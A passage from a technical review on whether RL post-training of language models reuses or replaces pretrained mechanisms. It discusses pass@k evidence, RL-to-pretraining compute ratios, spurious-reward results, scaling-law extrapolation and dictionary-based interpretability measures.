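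Accuracy at one attempt rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 14 in programming, and the average score on logic puzzles rose by 55. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in a mathematical box instead of the required tags. The model often made no meaningful progress on several of the harder kinds of puzzle. The team attributed this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggested further fine-tuning to supply them.

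*The Invisible Leash* tested two versions of the NVIDIA model against the distilled model it came from, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of its eight authors had also worked on the NVIDIA runs. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that the distilled model never solved, and failed on 175 that the distilled model solved. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, RL raised accuracy at a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the RL-trained model scored 28% at one attempt, compared with 4% for the distilled model, but at 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%.

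Some of these gains and losses must be chance, because two batches of samples from the same model would also give different results on questions it almost never solves. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is probably real. Lucky guesses can also inflate scores. On AIME 2024, the distilled model solved 28 of 30 problems in 8,192 attempts and the first NVIDIA version solved 25. Because each problem has only 1,000 possible answers and the reasoning wasn't checked, the distilled model's lead may partly reflect more varied guessing.

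Wu and colleagues also found three kinds of puzzle on which the first version stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts they tested. These puzzles are the best candidates for new behaviour in the long runs. However, some of the distilled model's failures on them could still be due to format, and nobody has compared the circuits the two models use on them.

The 2,000-step continuation by Du and colleagues is smaller but shows how a short run can mislead. Their 600-step run seemed to have reached a plateau, with hardly any improvement in mathematics once formatting was set aside. The cause turned out to be the training schedule, which had been shrinking the learning rate towards zero. When they resumed with a constant learning rate for another 2,000 steps, the results were:

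| | Starting model | After the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, in any format | 30.0% | 40.8% |
| Right answer, in the wrapper | 5.0% | 40.8% |
| Wrapper present | 10.8% | 98.3% |

The gain in format-independent accuracy, which didn't appear in the shorter run, seems to reflect better mathematics. If the test again had 120 problems, as seems likely from the percentages, the number of correct answers rose from 36 to 49. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, particularly since the starting model scored 27.5% in another evaluation.

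Du and colleagues also took 29 word problems that a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so they were not far beyond its ability. RL made existing successes more reliable in that model. We can't tell from this result whether the starting model in the continuation could have solved the 13 or so extra problems.

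### What each experiment tested

| Experiment | New behaviour | New combination of old steps | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, grammar | Tested with 1,024 samples, and found | Tested by checking every rewrite, and found | Not tested |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, circuits | Tested against the SFT model only, and found | Tested by checking every step, and found | Not tested |
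| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Tested by sorting answers by strategy, and not found | Tested, and found only when SFT had seeded it | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues | Tested through move probabilities; rare moves became common | Partly tested, through the written reasoning | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, on NVIDIA's models | Tested with up to 16,384 samples, and rarely found | Not tested | Not tested |
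| Du and colleagues, continuation | Accuracy only | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column has no results, so any conclusion about mechanisms from these experiments is an inference. For the NVIDIA models and the two agent studies, that inference rests on pass@k or a similar score. Wu and colleagues present these scores as evidence that RL mostly preserves what was already there, while the agent studies present them as evidence that RL adds capability, but we can't tell from a count of solved problems which computation solved them. Rojas Nunez and colleagues did compare circuits during RL, and found that the share of the original heads still in the circuit rose slightly between the first and second passes through the data, from 69.8% to 72.5%. More RL therefore needn't mean less overlap, although two passes is not a long run.

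The macros in the grammar experiment support a stronger inference than pass@k does. When the pretrained model reduces bbqjg to b, it writes down the intermediate word sqjg, which it can read back before the next step. After RL, the model skips that line, so it must either work out sqjg internally or have learned a direct association between bbqjg and b. If it works out sqjg internally, old computations now feed into one another within the network, which is recombination. A direct association would be addition, since the model would have learned a new rule. Switching off the components that contract bb to s would help tell these apart, because the macro should fail if it still depends on them and work otherwise.

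## Why might open models with small reinforcement learning budgets mislead?

The reinforcement learning runs whose features and circuits researchers have examined were very small compared with pretraining. How much we can learn from them depends on how much smaller they were than commercial runs and how else they differed.

### The compute ratio

The compute ratio is the compute spent on RL divided by the compute spent on pretraining the same model. Shen and colleagues set out the usual way of estimating both in an appendix. Reading or writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Pretraining does both for each of its $T$ tokens, so for a model with $N$ parameters

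$$C_{pre} \approx 6NT$$

In RL, the model first generates the rollouts, at two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them, at six. With $R$ rollout tokens in all,

$$C_{RL} \approx 8NR$$

If the run also penalises drift from a reference model, that model has to read every rollout too, and the 8 becomes a 10. The number of parameters cancels when we divide:

$$\frac{C_{RL}}{C_{pre}} \approx \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{R}{T}$$

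A run of 2,000 steps, with 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens at each step, produces about 4.1 billion rollout tokens. Qwen's developers pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens. Each rollout token takes about a third more compute than a pretraining token, because the model has to generate it as well as train on it. The run would therefore use about 0.03% as much compute as pretraining. To match pretraining compute, it would need about 13.5 trillion rollout tokens, or 6.6 million steps at the same batch size.

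Many published runs are smaller than this. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with at most about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes over ten million times as many. Even the long NVIDIA runs, at about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, used only an estimated 0.4% to 7% of pretraining compute, assuming H100-class chips. The range is wide because converting GPU-hours into operations requires a guess about utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The estimate uses the utilisation rates for RL in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

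Researchers use small RL budgets mostly because large runs take so much compute. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one RL step on DeepSeek-V3.2 used 512 accelerators for about 50 minutes, or 427 accelerator-hours. At that rate, 2,000 steps would take about 850,000 accelerator-hours. The paper proposes removing most of the model's experts (the blocks of parameters from which it selects a few for each token), which cuts the compute per step 33-fold. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reward rose by roughly the same amount in the reduced models as in the original. The reduced models help engineers find faults in a training run, but the removed experts may have contained the mechanisms that a researcher wants to study.

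### What the large runs spend

In December 2024, RL still used very little compute compared with pretraining. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours and all of post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2% as much. The R1-Zero RL run, which started from the same base model, took 101,000 GPU-hours by the figures for *DeepSeek-R1*, or 3.8% of pretraining.

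That run was even smaller when measured in operations. If we guess that its 5.3 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, the formula with a reference model gives about 0.6%. The two figures differ because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle, which is why Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for RL. A run that matches pretraining in GPU-hours may therefore perform far fewer operations, and companies seldom say which unit they mean.

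The clearest public statement that a model's post-training used more compute than its pretraining is in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Cursor built this version of its coding agent by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. It doesn't name that model or say what unit of compute it used, and post-training can include more than RL. If nearly all the post-training compute went to RL, Composer 1 had already received RL worth at least 5% of pretraining compute.

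The RL share of compute is harder to determine for later versions of Composer. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, as reported in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the rest as continued pretraining on mostly code, a short SFT phase and then RL. Continued pretraining is next-token prediction, so it counts as pretraining compute, but Robinson's figure doesn't separate it from RL. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%.

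Figures for the largest developers mostly come from analysts. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that Qwen was using around 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google used under 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch and has used more since. They also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training alone, but they give no compute ratio for those models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes RL as a small fraction of training cost in the early days of o1 and o3.

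| Model | What the figure covers | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training, GPU-hours | 0.2% | Developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL, GPU-hours | 3.8% | Reported GPU-hours |
| Qwen, around January 2026 | All post-training | About 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All post-training | Under 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training | Over 100% | Developer's statement |
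| Composer 2 | All of Cursor's training, including continued pretraining | About 300% | Developer's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | The same | About 570% | Second-hand |

The highest ratios come from a company that, for Composer 2 at least, didn't pay for the pretraining. A developer that starts from a free base model has an incentive to spend its whole budget on later training. One that pays for both stages has to divide its budget between them, and Shen and colleagues measured the best split in their chess models. As the total budget for their 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32%. Under a law fitted to all their runs, the best share is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which studies a network simple enough to analyze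 mathematically, finds that the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls. In both studies, pretraining keeps the largest share. These are toy systems, so they are weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI does, but they show that more total compute needn't mean an ever-higher ratio.

For some models, the ratio isn't well defined. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists, each with SFT and then GRPO in its own domain. A final model then learns from them by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own attempts and the specialists supply target probabilities. This step replaced the mixed RL stage used for DeepSeek's previous model. Because the released model learned the results of RL through the specialists, comparing it with its base would also measure the effect of distillation.

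### Is compute the right measure?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a unit of compute teaches a model far less in RL than in pretraining. He sets out the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining the model can already predict most of the text, so each new token tells it perhaps 3 bits. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole rollout tells it at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the reward is worth

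$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches 1 when $p$ is one half and falls to about 0.34 when one attempt in 16 succeeds. Spread over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Agent tasks can take a million tokens, which lowers it to a millionth. Ord puts the overall loss at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Even at parity, reinforcement learning supplies much less information than pretraining. The example run has about a million rollouts, so its rewards carry at most about a million bits. Extending it to 13.5 trillion tokens would give 3.4 billion rollouts and at most 3.4 billion bits. Pretraining on 18 trillion tokens supplied about 54 trillion bits, some 16,000 times more. If the amount of information limits how much training can build, a model trained well past parity should still rely mostly on mechanisms from pretraining.

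The information bound is looser than it looks, which weakens the argument for persistence. Ord gives several reasons, including that rewards can give partial credit and that most of what pretraining teaches is useless for any given task (his example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board), whereas the outcome of a task nearly always matters to that task. For mechanisms in particular, a new procedure may take very few bits to specify if its parts already exist, since a few thousand well-placed bits could change which parts feed into which. RL also took board-game networks from random weights to superhuman play, so the bound doesn't rule out new mechanisms in a narrow domain.

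Companies are also moving away from training signals of one bit per rollout. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, when the agent makes a local mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the trainers insert a hint at that point in the text and record the model's token probabilities with the hint present. They then train the model to match those probabilities on that turn without the hint. This gives a signal at every token of the turn. But the teacher is the same model with a hint added, so the method trains the model to do by default what it can already do when prompted, which should favour reuse of existing mechanisms.

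Ord's best guess is that RL succeeds by teaching narrow skills deeply, while pretraining teaches broadly. If so, a large RL run could rebuild the mechanisms for writing code and leave nearly everything else unchanged. A researcher who looked for change in, say, the representation of honesty might then report that pretrained mechanisms persist, but the conclusion would hold only for honesty.

Total compute also doesn't show how a run uses it. Wilhelm and Kao divide it into generating rollouts, updating the weights and running any model that does the scoring. In their runs with 3-billion-parameter models, the best results, measured by each run's own reward, came when updates used about 72% of compute if a fixed rule gave the score, and about 44% if a separate 7-billion-parameter model did. The choice of algorithm matters at least as much. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which an improved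 method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. *DeepSearch* (2025) argues that systematic search during training achieves more than training for longer. These differences are a reason to consider measures of dose other than total compute.

The number of training steps may predict new mechanisms better than compute does, if those mechanisms form through a long series of small updates, as the macros did in the grammar experiment. By this count, commercial runs may be closer to open ones than the compute ratio suggests. Cursor says that rollouts can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens. A run with 8,192 rollouts per step, each of 200,000 tokens, would reach 13.5 trillion tokens in about 8,200 steps, fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400. The batch size is hypothetical, since companies rarely publish theirs, but the example shows that a thousandfold increase in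 compute needn't involve many more updates to the weights.

A second is the distance between the trained model and its base, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{RL}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{base}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence from the starting model is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of how much more likely each answer has become, measured as a log ratio. It is useful because it measures how far training has moved the model, and two runs with the same compute can move it very different distances. But a new formatting habit can increase the divergence substantially without any change in reasoning. The divergence is also hard to estimate in the runs where it matters most. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that many open implementations use an estimator that is accurate when the two models are close but extremely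 noisy when they are far apart. Cursor went back to averaging the plain log ratio.

A third factor is the variety of tasks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains an agent that researches questions and writes reports. With a pool of 9,000 tasks, the agent took 140 steps and about a seventh of the rollouts to match the score an earlier open agent reached at 1,900 steps. Training beyond roughly one pass through the pool brought no benefit and sometimes did harm. With 18,000 tasks, the score was slightly higher at step 280 (69.4, against 68.3). More compute on the same tasks would have counted as more reinforcement learning without improving the agent. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice for Composer 2, and it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for version 2.5.

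These measures would rank the same runs differently, and nobody knows which of them tracks changes in mechanisms. A compute ratio of 1 is a convenient reference point, but there is no particular reason to expect mechanisms to change at that ratio.

### Which way the other differences push

Experiments on open models differ from large commercial runs in more than the amount of RL. Most of the differences make reuse of pretrained mechanisms look more complete than it would be in a large run, but two make it look less complete.

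| Feature of many open experiments | Direction of the bias | Do large commercial runs share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little RL for the amount of pretraining | Towards reuse | Some do |
| Reasoning or agent data already in the base model | Towards reuse | Yes |
| Distillation before RL | Depends on which model serves as the baseline | Some do |
| Gains that are mostly format | Towards reuse | Probably much less |
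| Gains that don't require correct rewards | Towards reuse | Unknown |
| Mathematics only | Towards reuse | No |
| A penalty for drifting from a reference model | Towards reuse | At least some do |
| Tight limits on the length of answers | Towards loss of old mechanisms | Probably less |
| A weakly pretrained starting model | Towards new mechanisms | No |

**The base model may already contain the results of RL.** Developers now often end pretraining with mid-training, which is next-token prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports adding agentic data at this stage, meaning records of models working through tasks with tools. Kourabi and Patel say that companies save the logs of RL runs and use them in mid-training for later models.

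Suppose that RL builds a new mechanism for operating a web browser in one generation of models, and the developer adds transcripts of successful sessions to the mid-training data for the next. The new base model may acquire the mechanism by learning to predict those transcripts. If it does, a researcher who compares the new base model with its RL-trained version will find the mechanism in both and record it as pretrained. That is correct by the definition of persistence, but it hides the fact that RL originally built the mechanism. Large commercial models have this problem at least as badly as open ones, so more RL compute won't solve it. Researchers need a base model whose training data they can inspect, or one that predates reasoning models.

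Distillation before RL raises a similar difficulty. As is typical of open work, *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses Qwen models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, alongside Qwen3 base models, and stops training after about one pass over the data. If the distilled model is the baseline, RL will seem to build little, because the model already acquired R1's reasoning habits during distillation. Using the original base model instead attributes distillation's changes to RL, and this error can be large because distillation moves the weights much further than RL does. Separating the effects of distillation and RL requires checkpoints from just before and just after RL.

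**The gains may require very little learning.** In Du and colleagues' 600-step run, the model mostly learned a formatting habit, so its reuse of pretrained mechanisms is weak evidence about runs that teach a model to do something difficult.

An experiment with deliberately useless rewards makes the problem more vivid. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied what earned the reward. These are the gains on MATH-500:

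| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics (zero bits, in Ord's terms), yet training on them produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a habit Qwen2.5-Math learned in earlier training, reasoning in Python code that is never run. The model solves more problems when it does this, and RL raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards.

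Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction, probably because of the clip in the GRPO objective. Their effects would otherwise cancel out on average. If the clip sets the limit at a 20% rise, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches it at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never does, because a probability can't exceed 1. As a result, random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This happened to help Qwen2.5-Math, but the same rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

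A study of the randomly rewarded model's circuits would have found reuse, since the model had nothing to learn. A study of a model trained with correct rewards, which gained only 8 points more, might have found much the same. This matters because much of the evidence described so far comes from Qwen models trained on mathematics. A random-reward run from the same starting checkpoint would be a good control, because any change in features or circuits that also appears in that run can't come from learning the task. It would serve the same purpose as the null step for sparse autoencoders.

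**Pretrained mechanisms are easy to reuse in mathematics.** The web has many school and competition problems with worked solutions, and developers add more to pretraining data, so a base model probably has some mechanism for nearly every step. Commercial RL includes much less familiar tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that companies buy imitation websites for about $20,000 each to train agents in, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The median task in Cursor's internal benchmark, which is drawn from its engineers' real sessions, changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks.

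Some of the trained skills have few precedents in human writing. When a Composer rollout fills the model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from that alone, sometimes several times in one task. The final reward applies to both the summaries and the actions, so RL favours summaries that the model can use to continue the task. People do write notes to themselves, and the skill may well draw on the mechanisms a base model uses to summarise a report. But if RL builds mechanisms that pretraining had little reason to build, they are more likely to turn up in a skill like this than in algebra.

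A penalty for drifting from a reference model makes reuse of pretrained mechanisms more likely, almost by design. A high penalty can stop reinforcement learning from finding any other mechanisms, as may have happened in the arithmetic models of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. But this gives less reason to distrust open results than it might seem, because Composer 2 was trained with a similar penalty, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing the penalty barely affected how many weights changed. It matters more whether the reference stays fixed at the starting model or is updated during training.

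Limits on answer length can distort the result in the opposite direction. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained small Qwen models on mathematics using GRPO, with a cap on answer length and no penalty for drift. After training on a hard set of problems with an 8,000-token cap, Qwen3.5-4B beat its base model by 41.3 percentage points on AIME problems at that length. With 64,000 tokens allowed, it scored 22.3 points below the base model. The base model kept improving with the extra tokens, while the trained model had learned to stop. Training on easier problems, where fewer attempts hit the cap, preserved the ability to use more tokens.

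A comparison at 64,000 tokens would suggest that RL had destroyed a pretrained ability to reason at length, but RL may only have taught the model to finish early, leaving the old mechanism in place but unused. Switching the mechanism back on, for example by preventing the model from ending its answer, would help to distinguish these possibilities. In either case, much of the effect comes from the token cap in training, so a commercial run that allows hundreds of thousands of tokens is less likely to produce it.

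### When a weak model has to build more

RL compute can be made comparable to pretraining compute if the model is small and its pretraining short. For Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter chess model, RL used up to about half as much compute as all the training before it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* pretrains on only 10 billion tokens, then splits a further budget between mid-training and RL, with RL getting 20%, 50% or 80%. It converts RL compute into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens so that the two can be compared. Experiments like these avoid the main bias of open work but introduce another, because a weak model has less to reuse and may have to build mechanisms during RL that a better-trained model would already have.

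In the chess experiments, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL for the smallest model, which has 20 million parameters, as it began to solve puzzles it had rarely solved in 16 attempts. In larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. A researcher would have concluded from the smallest model alone that RL widens what a model can do, but from the larger ones alone that it mostly makes existing successes more reliable.

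But Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, that small models reused more, because their hybrids recovered much more of RL's gain on harder problems in small models than in large ones. Both findings can be right, since a small model isn't necessarily weak at its task. Qwen's smallest models were trained on trillions of tokens, including a lot of mathematics, so even one with 0.5 billion parameters may already contain most of the mechanisms RL could teach it to use. The smallest chess model had little capacity and was trained on far less data. Reuse should depend on how much of the mechanism needed for the task the model has when RL begins, and parameter count is a poor guide to that.

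Pretraining also affects how much a model improves with RL. Shen and colleagues found that the chess models' improvement per tenfold increase in RL compute grew with the number of pretraining tokens. They estimated a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model, the only one trained long enough to approach one. The estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles, depending on the pretraining checkpoint RL started from, and was higher for checkpoints that predicted human games better. The rate of improvement also grew with pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Cursor found that more continued pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model led to higher reward after an identical RL run, but it compared only three checkpoints.

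Pretraining's influence didn't fade as RL went on in these runs. We might expect it to fade if RL replaced the pretrained machinery wholesale, so this is modest evidence that the machinery persists. The result is also compatible with RL adding new machinery, since a better starting model would earn more rewards early and so have more to learn from, whatever it then built. The strongest starting models seem to gain the most from RL while having the least need for new machinery. So if a lightly pretrained model built new circuits at parity, that would show that RL can build them, but not that it would do so in a frontier model.

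## Which trends are worth extrapolating?

Researchers have examined features and circuits only in RL runs that fall far short of a compute ratio of 1, so any forecast about mechanisms at that ratio has to extend a trend from much smaller runs. Researchers have the most practice extrapolating performance, so performance forecasts are a good way to see what extrapolation can and can't do.

### The sigmoid law for performance

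Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of running RL, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They held back 1,000 problems from the training set and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

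$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent on RL so far, $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point, and $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises. In the longest run, $B$ was about 1.7, which means the model makes about 76% of its eventual gain by twice $C_{mid}$ and 98% by ten times $C_{mid}$.

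Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the longest run's results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and estimated a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. They then trained to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling. These forecasts were good, but they extended to only 2 to 2.8 times the compute covered by the fits, whereas extrapolating from a compute ratio of 0.0003 to 1 means extending a trend by a factor of more than 3,000.

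The law also describes only one model, trained on one dataset and tested on problems from the same source, and it holds only when the training recipe is stable. Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe that broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. They kept the design choices that scaled well and dropped the others, so the final curve is regular partly because of that selection.

The fitted ceiling $A$ depends on the recipe as well as on what pretraining supplied, so it isn't necessarily the limit of what the pretrained mechanisms can do. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, even though more precise arithmetic doesn't add any mechanisms to the base model.

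The forecast also depends on the formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, $R_C = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same results, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The two formulas gave very different ceilings even though the sigmoid turns into a power law well above $C_{mid}$, so both curves have the same shape as they near the ceiling.

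### When two curves fit equally well

Most RL runs are too short to show a plateau. Shen and colleagues had this problem with most of their chess models and used a simpler law instead:

$$R(C) = R_{ref} + B_{lin}\,\log_{10}(C/C_{ref})$$

$R_{ref}$ is the performance at some reference amount of compute $C_{ref}$, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, $B_{lin}$. This is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and Shen and colleagues derive it as a local approximation to the sigmoid. The approximation can hold over a fairly wide range of compute. If $B = 1$, the slope of the sigmoid varies by only about 16% as the model goes from 30% to 70% of its eventual gain, which takes more than five times as much compute. A researcher with data only from that range would have little chance of detecting the curvature.

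*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both laws on two runs of Qwen3-14B-Base. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. The paper fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. On the average score, both laws fitted the first 200 steps with $R^2$ above 0.99. On single benchmarks, $R^2$ ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99.

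After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. Scores in the run with added coding problems began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them. Forecasts of mathematics scores were reliable over this range, while those for coding and planning were more erratic. Cheng and colleagues could not have predicted from the early fit which curve each run would follow, because both curves passed through nearly all the early points.

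The fitted ceilings are even less trustworthy. For the mathematics run, the fitted sigmoid had a ceiling of 100% on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, and a halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours. For the other run, the ceiling on the same benchmark was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues fitted the scores against GPU-hours and 38.0% when they fitted the same scores against training steps.

### Smooth performance and hidden mechanisms

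Even a perfect forecast of performance would leave the question about mechanisms open, because reuse and replacement can both produce the same smooth curve.

Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and it uses the working one with probability $u$. If training climbs the gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of $u$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{u}{1-u} \;\propto\; u(1-u)$$

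Progress is slow while $u$ is tiny, because the model rarely tries the working approach. It is fastest around one half and slows again near 1, when few failures are left to correct, so the curve is S-shaped. Cheng and colleagues prove a more general version, in which RL shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies after the model has stopped getting better at carrying them out. Over a limited range, both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate that process closely.

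So pure reweighting predicts the observed curves, but that doesn't show that a pretrained mechanism persisted, because the equation doesn't depend on where the working approach came from. The approach could use a pretrained circuit, or one that RL assembled early in the run and then strengthened at the old circuit's expense. The grammar experiment of Abdulsalam and colleagues shows a similar replacement in written steps. Their model kept improving while its successful solutions shifted from single contractions to macros, and a plot of accuracy would not have revealed the change.

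Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies used by their mathematics-trained model and its base model. They took 16 answers from each model on each of 240 questions and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, and 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not used on that question. This is more informative than a score, but it is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because the base model could have up to about a 17% chance of using a strategy in any one answer and still not use it in 16.

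### Which quantities separate the hypotheses

A quantity is worth extrapolating if it changes regularly with compute and the rival hypotheses predict different values for it. Often, benchmark scores change regularly with compute, but the hypotheses don't predict different scores.

How regular a trend looks depends on the measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained game-playing agents from scratch. The average score per game didn't extrapolate well, since a game's designers may award points in lumps that have little to do with how much an agent has learned. So they compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and that line predicted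 results at up to 100 times the compute. But Elo ratings still measure performance, so they wouldn't help show whether pretrained mechanisms persist.

The table ranks six candidates by how differently the four hypotheses predict them. The entries describe what should happen as RL compute grows.

| Quantity | Reweighting | Recombination | Addition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity that only a fresh dictionary can reconstruct | Stays near zero | Stays near zero | Rises | Rises |
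| 2. Share of RL's gain recovered from base features | Stays high | Stays high if the method allows new combinations | Falls | Falls towards zero |
| 3. Damage from disabling the base circuit | Stays near total | Stays near total | Shrinks but remains | Shrinks to almost nothing |
| 4. Distance from the base policy | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| 5. Size of the weight update | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
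| 6. Benchmark score | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

**Activity that only a fresh dictionary can reconstruct.** Let $E_t(D)$ be the share of the variance in checkpoint $t$'s activity that a dictionary $D$ fails to reconstruct. $D_0$ is a dictionary trained on the base model, and $D_t$ is one of the same size trained on the checkpoint itself. The unexplained share is then

$$U_t = E_t(D_0) - E_t(D_t)$$

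The subtraction matters because a checkpoint's activity can become harder for any dictionary to reconstruct even when it contains no new features. Du and colleagues instead shared one dictionary among all their checkpoints. This quantity ranks first because two of the hypotheses predict that it will be roughly zero at any amount of compute, so a steady rise would count heavily against both. Researchers can also measure it without knowing in advance which circuit to look at.

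In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured half of this. Their training method uses a frozen base-model dictionary to choose which tokens of an attempt get credit. They ran the same mathematics text through a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after 250 steps of RL. The average cosine similarity between the model's real activity and the dictionary's reconstruction fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940. The share of squared length that the dictionary missed rose from about 8% to between 12% and 13%. On code, the similarity fell much less, from 0.952 to between 0.945 and 0.949.

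It would be very surprising if new features caused the whole rise on mathematics, because the run produced at most about 500 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. But Zhao and colleagues did not train a new dictionary on the later checkpoints, so we can't tell how much of the rise one would have removed. They also report that at least 94% of the thousand most active features were the same before and after the run. That overlap might be lower in an ordinary run, because the dictionary influenced what the model learned in this one.

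The measure is also weak because reconstruction error may have little to do with behavior. Across the 48 crosscoders that Shportko and colleagues trained on their tool-using model, the correlation between reconstruction error and the change in tool use was only 0.08. The size of the unexplained share may therefore not indicate whether it contains a mechanism that matters for the task. One remedy is to replace the checkpoint's activity with each dictionary's reconstruction in turn and compare how well the model performs.

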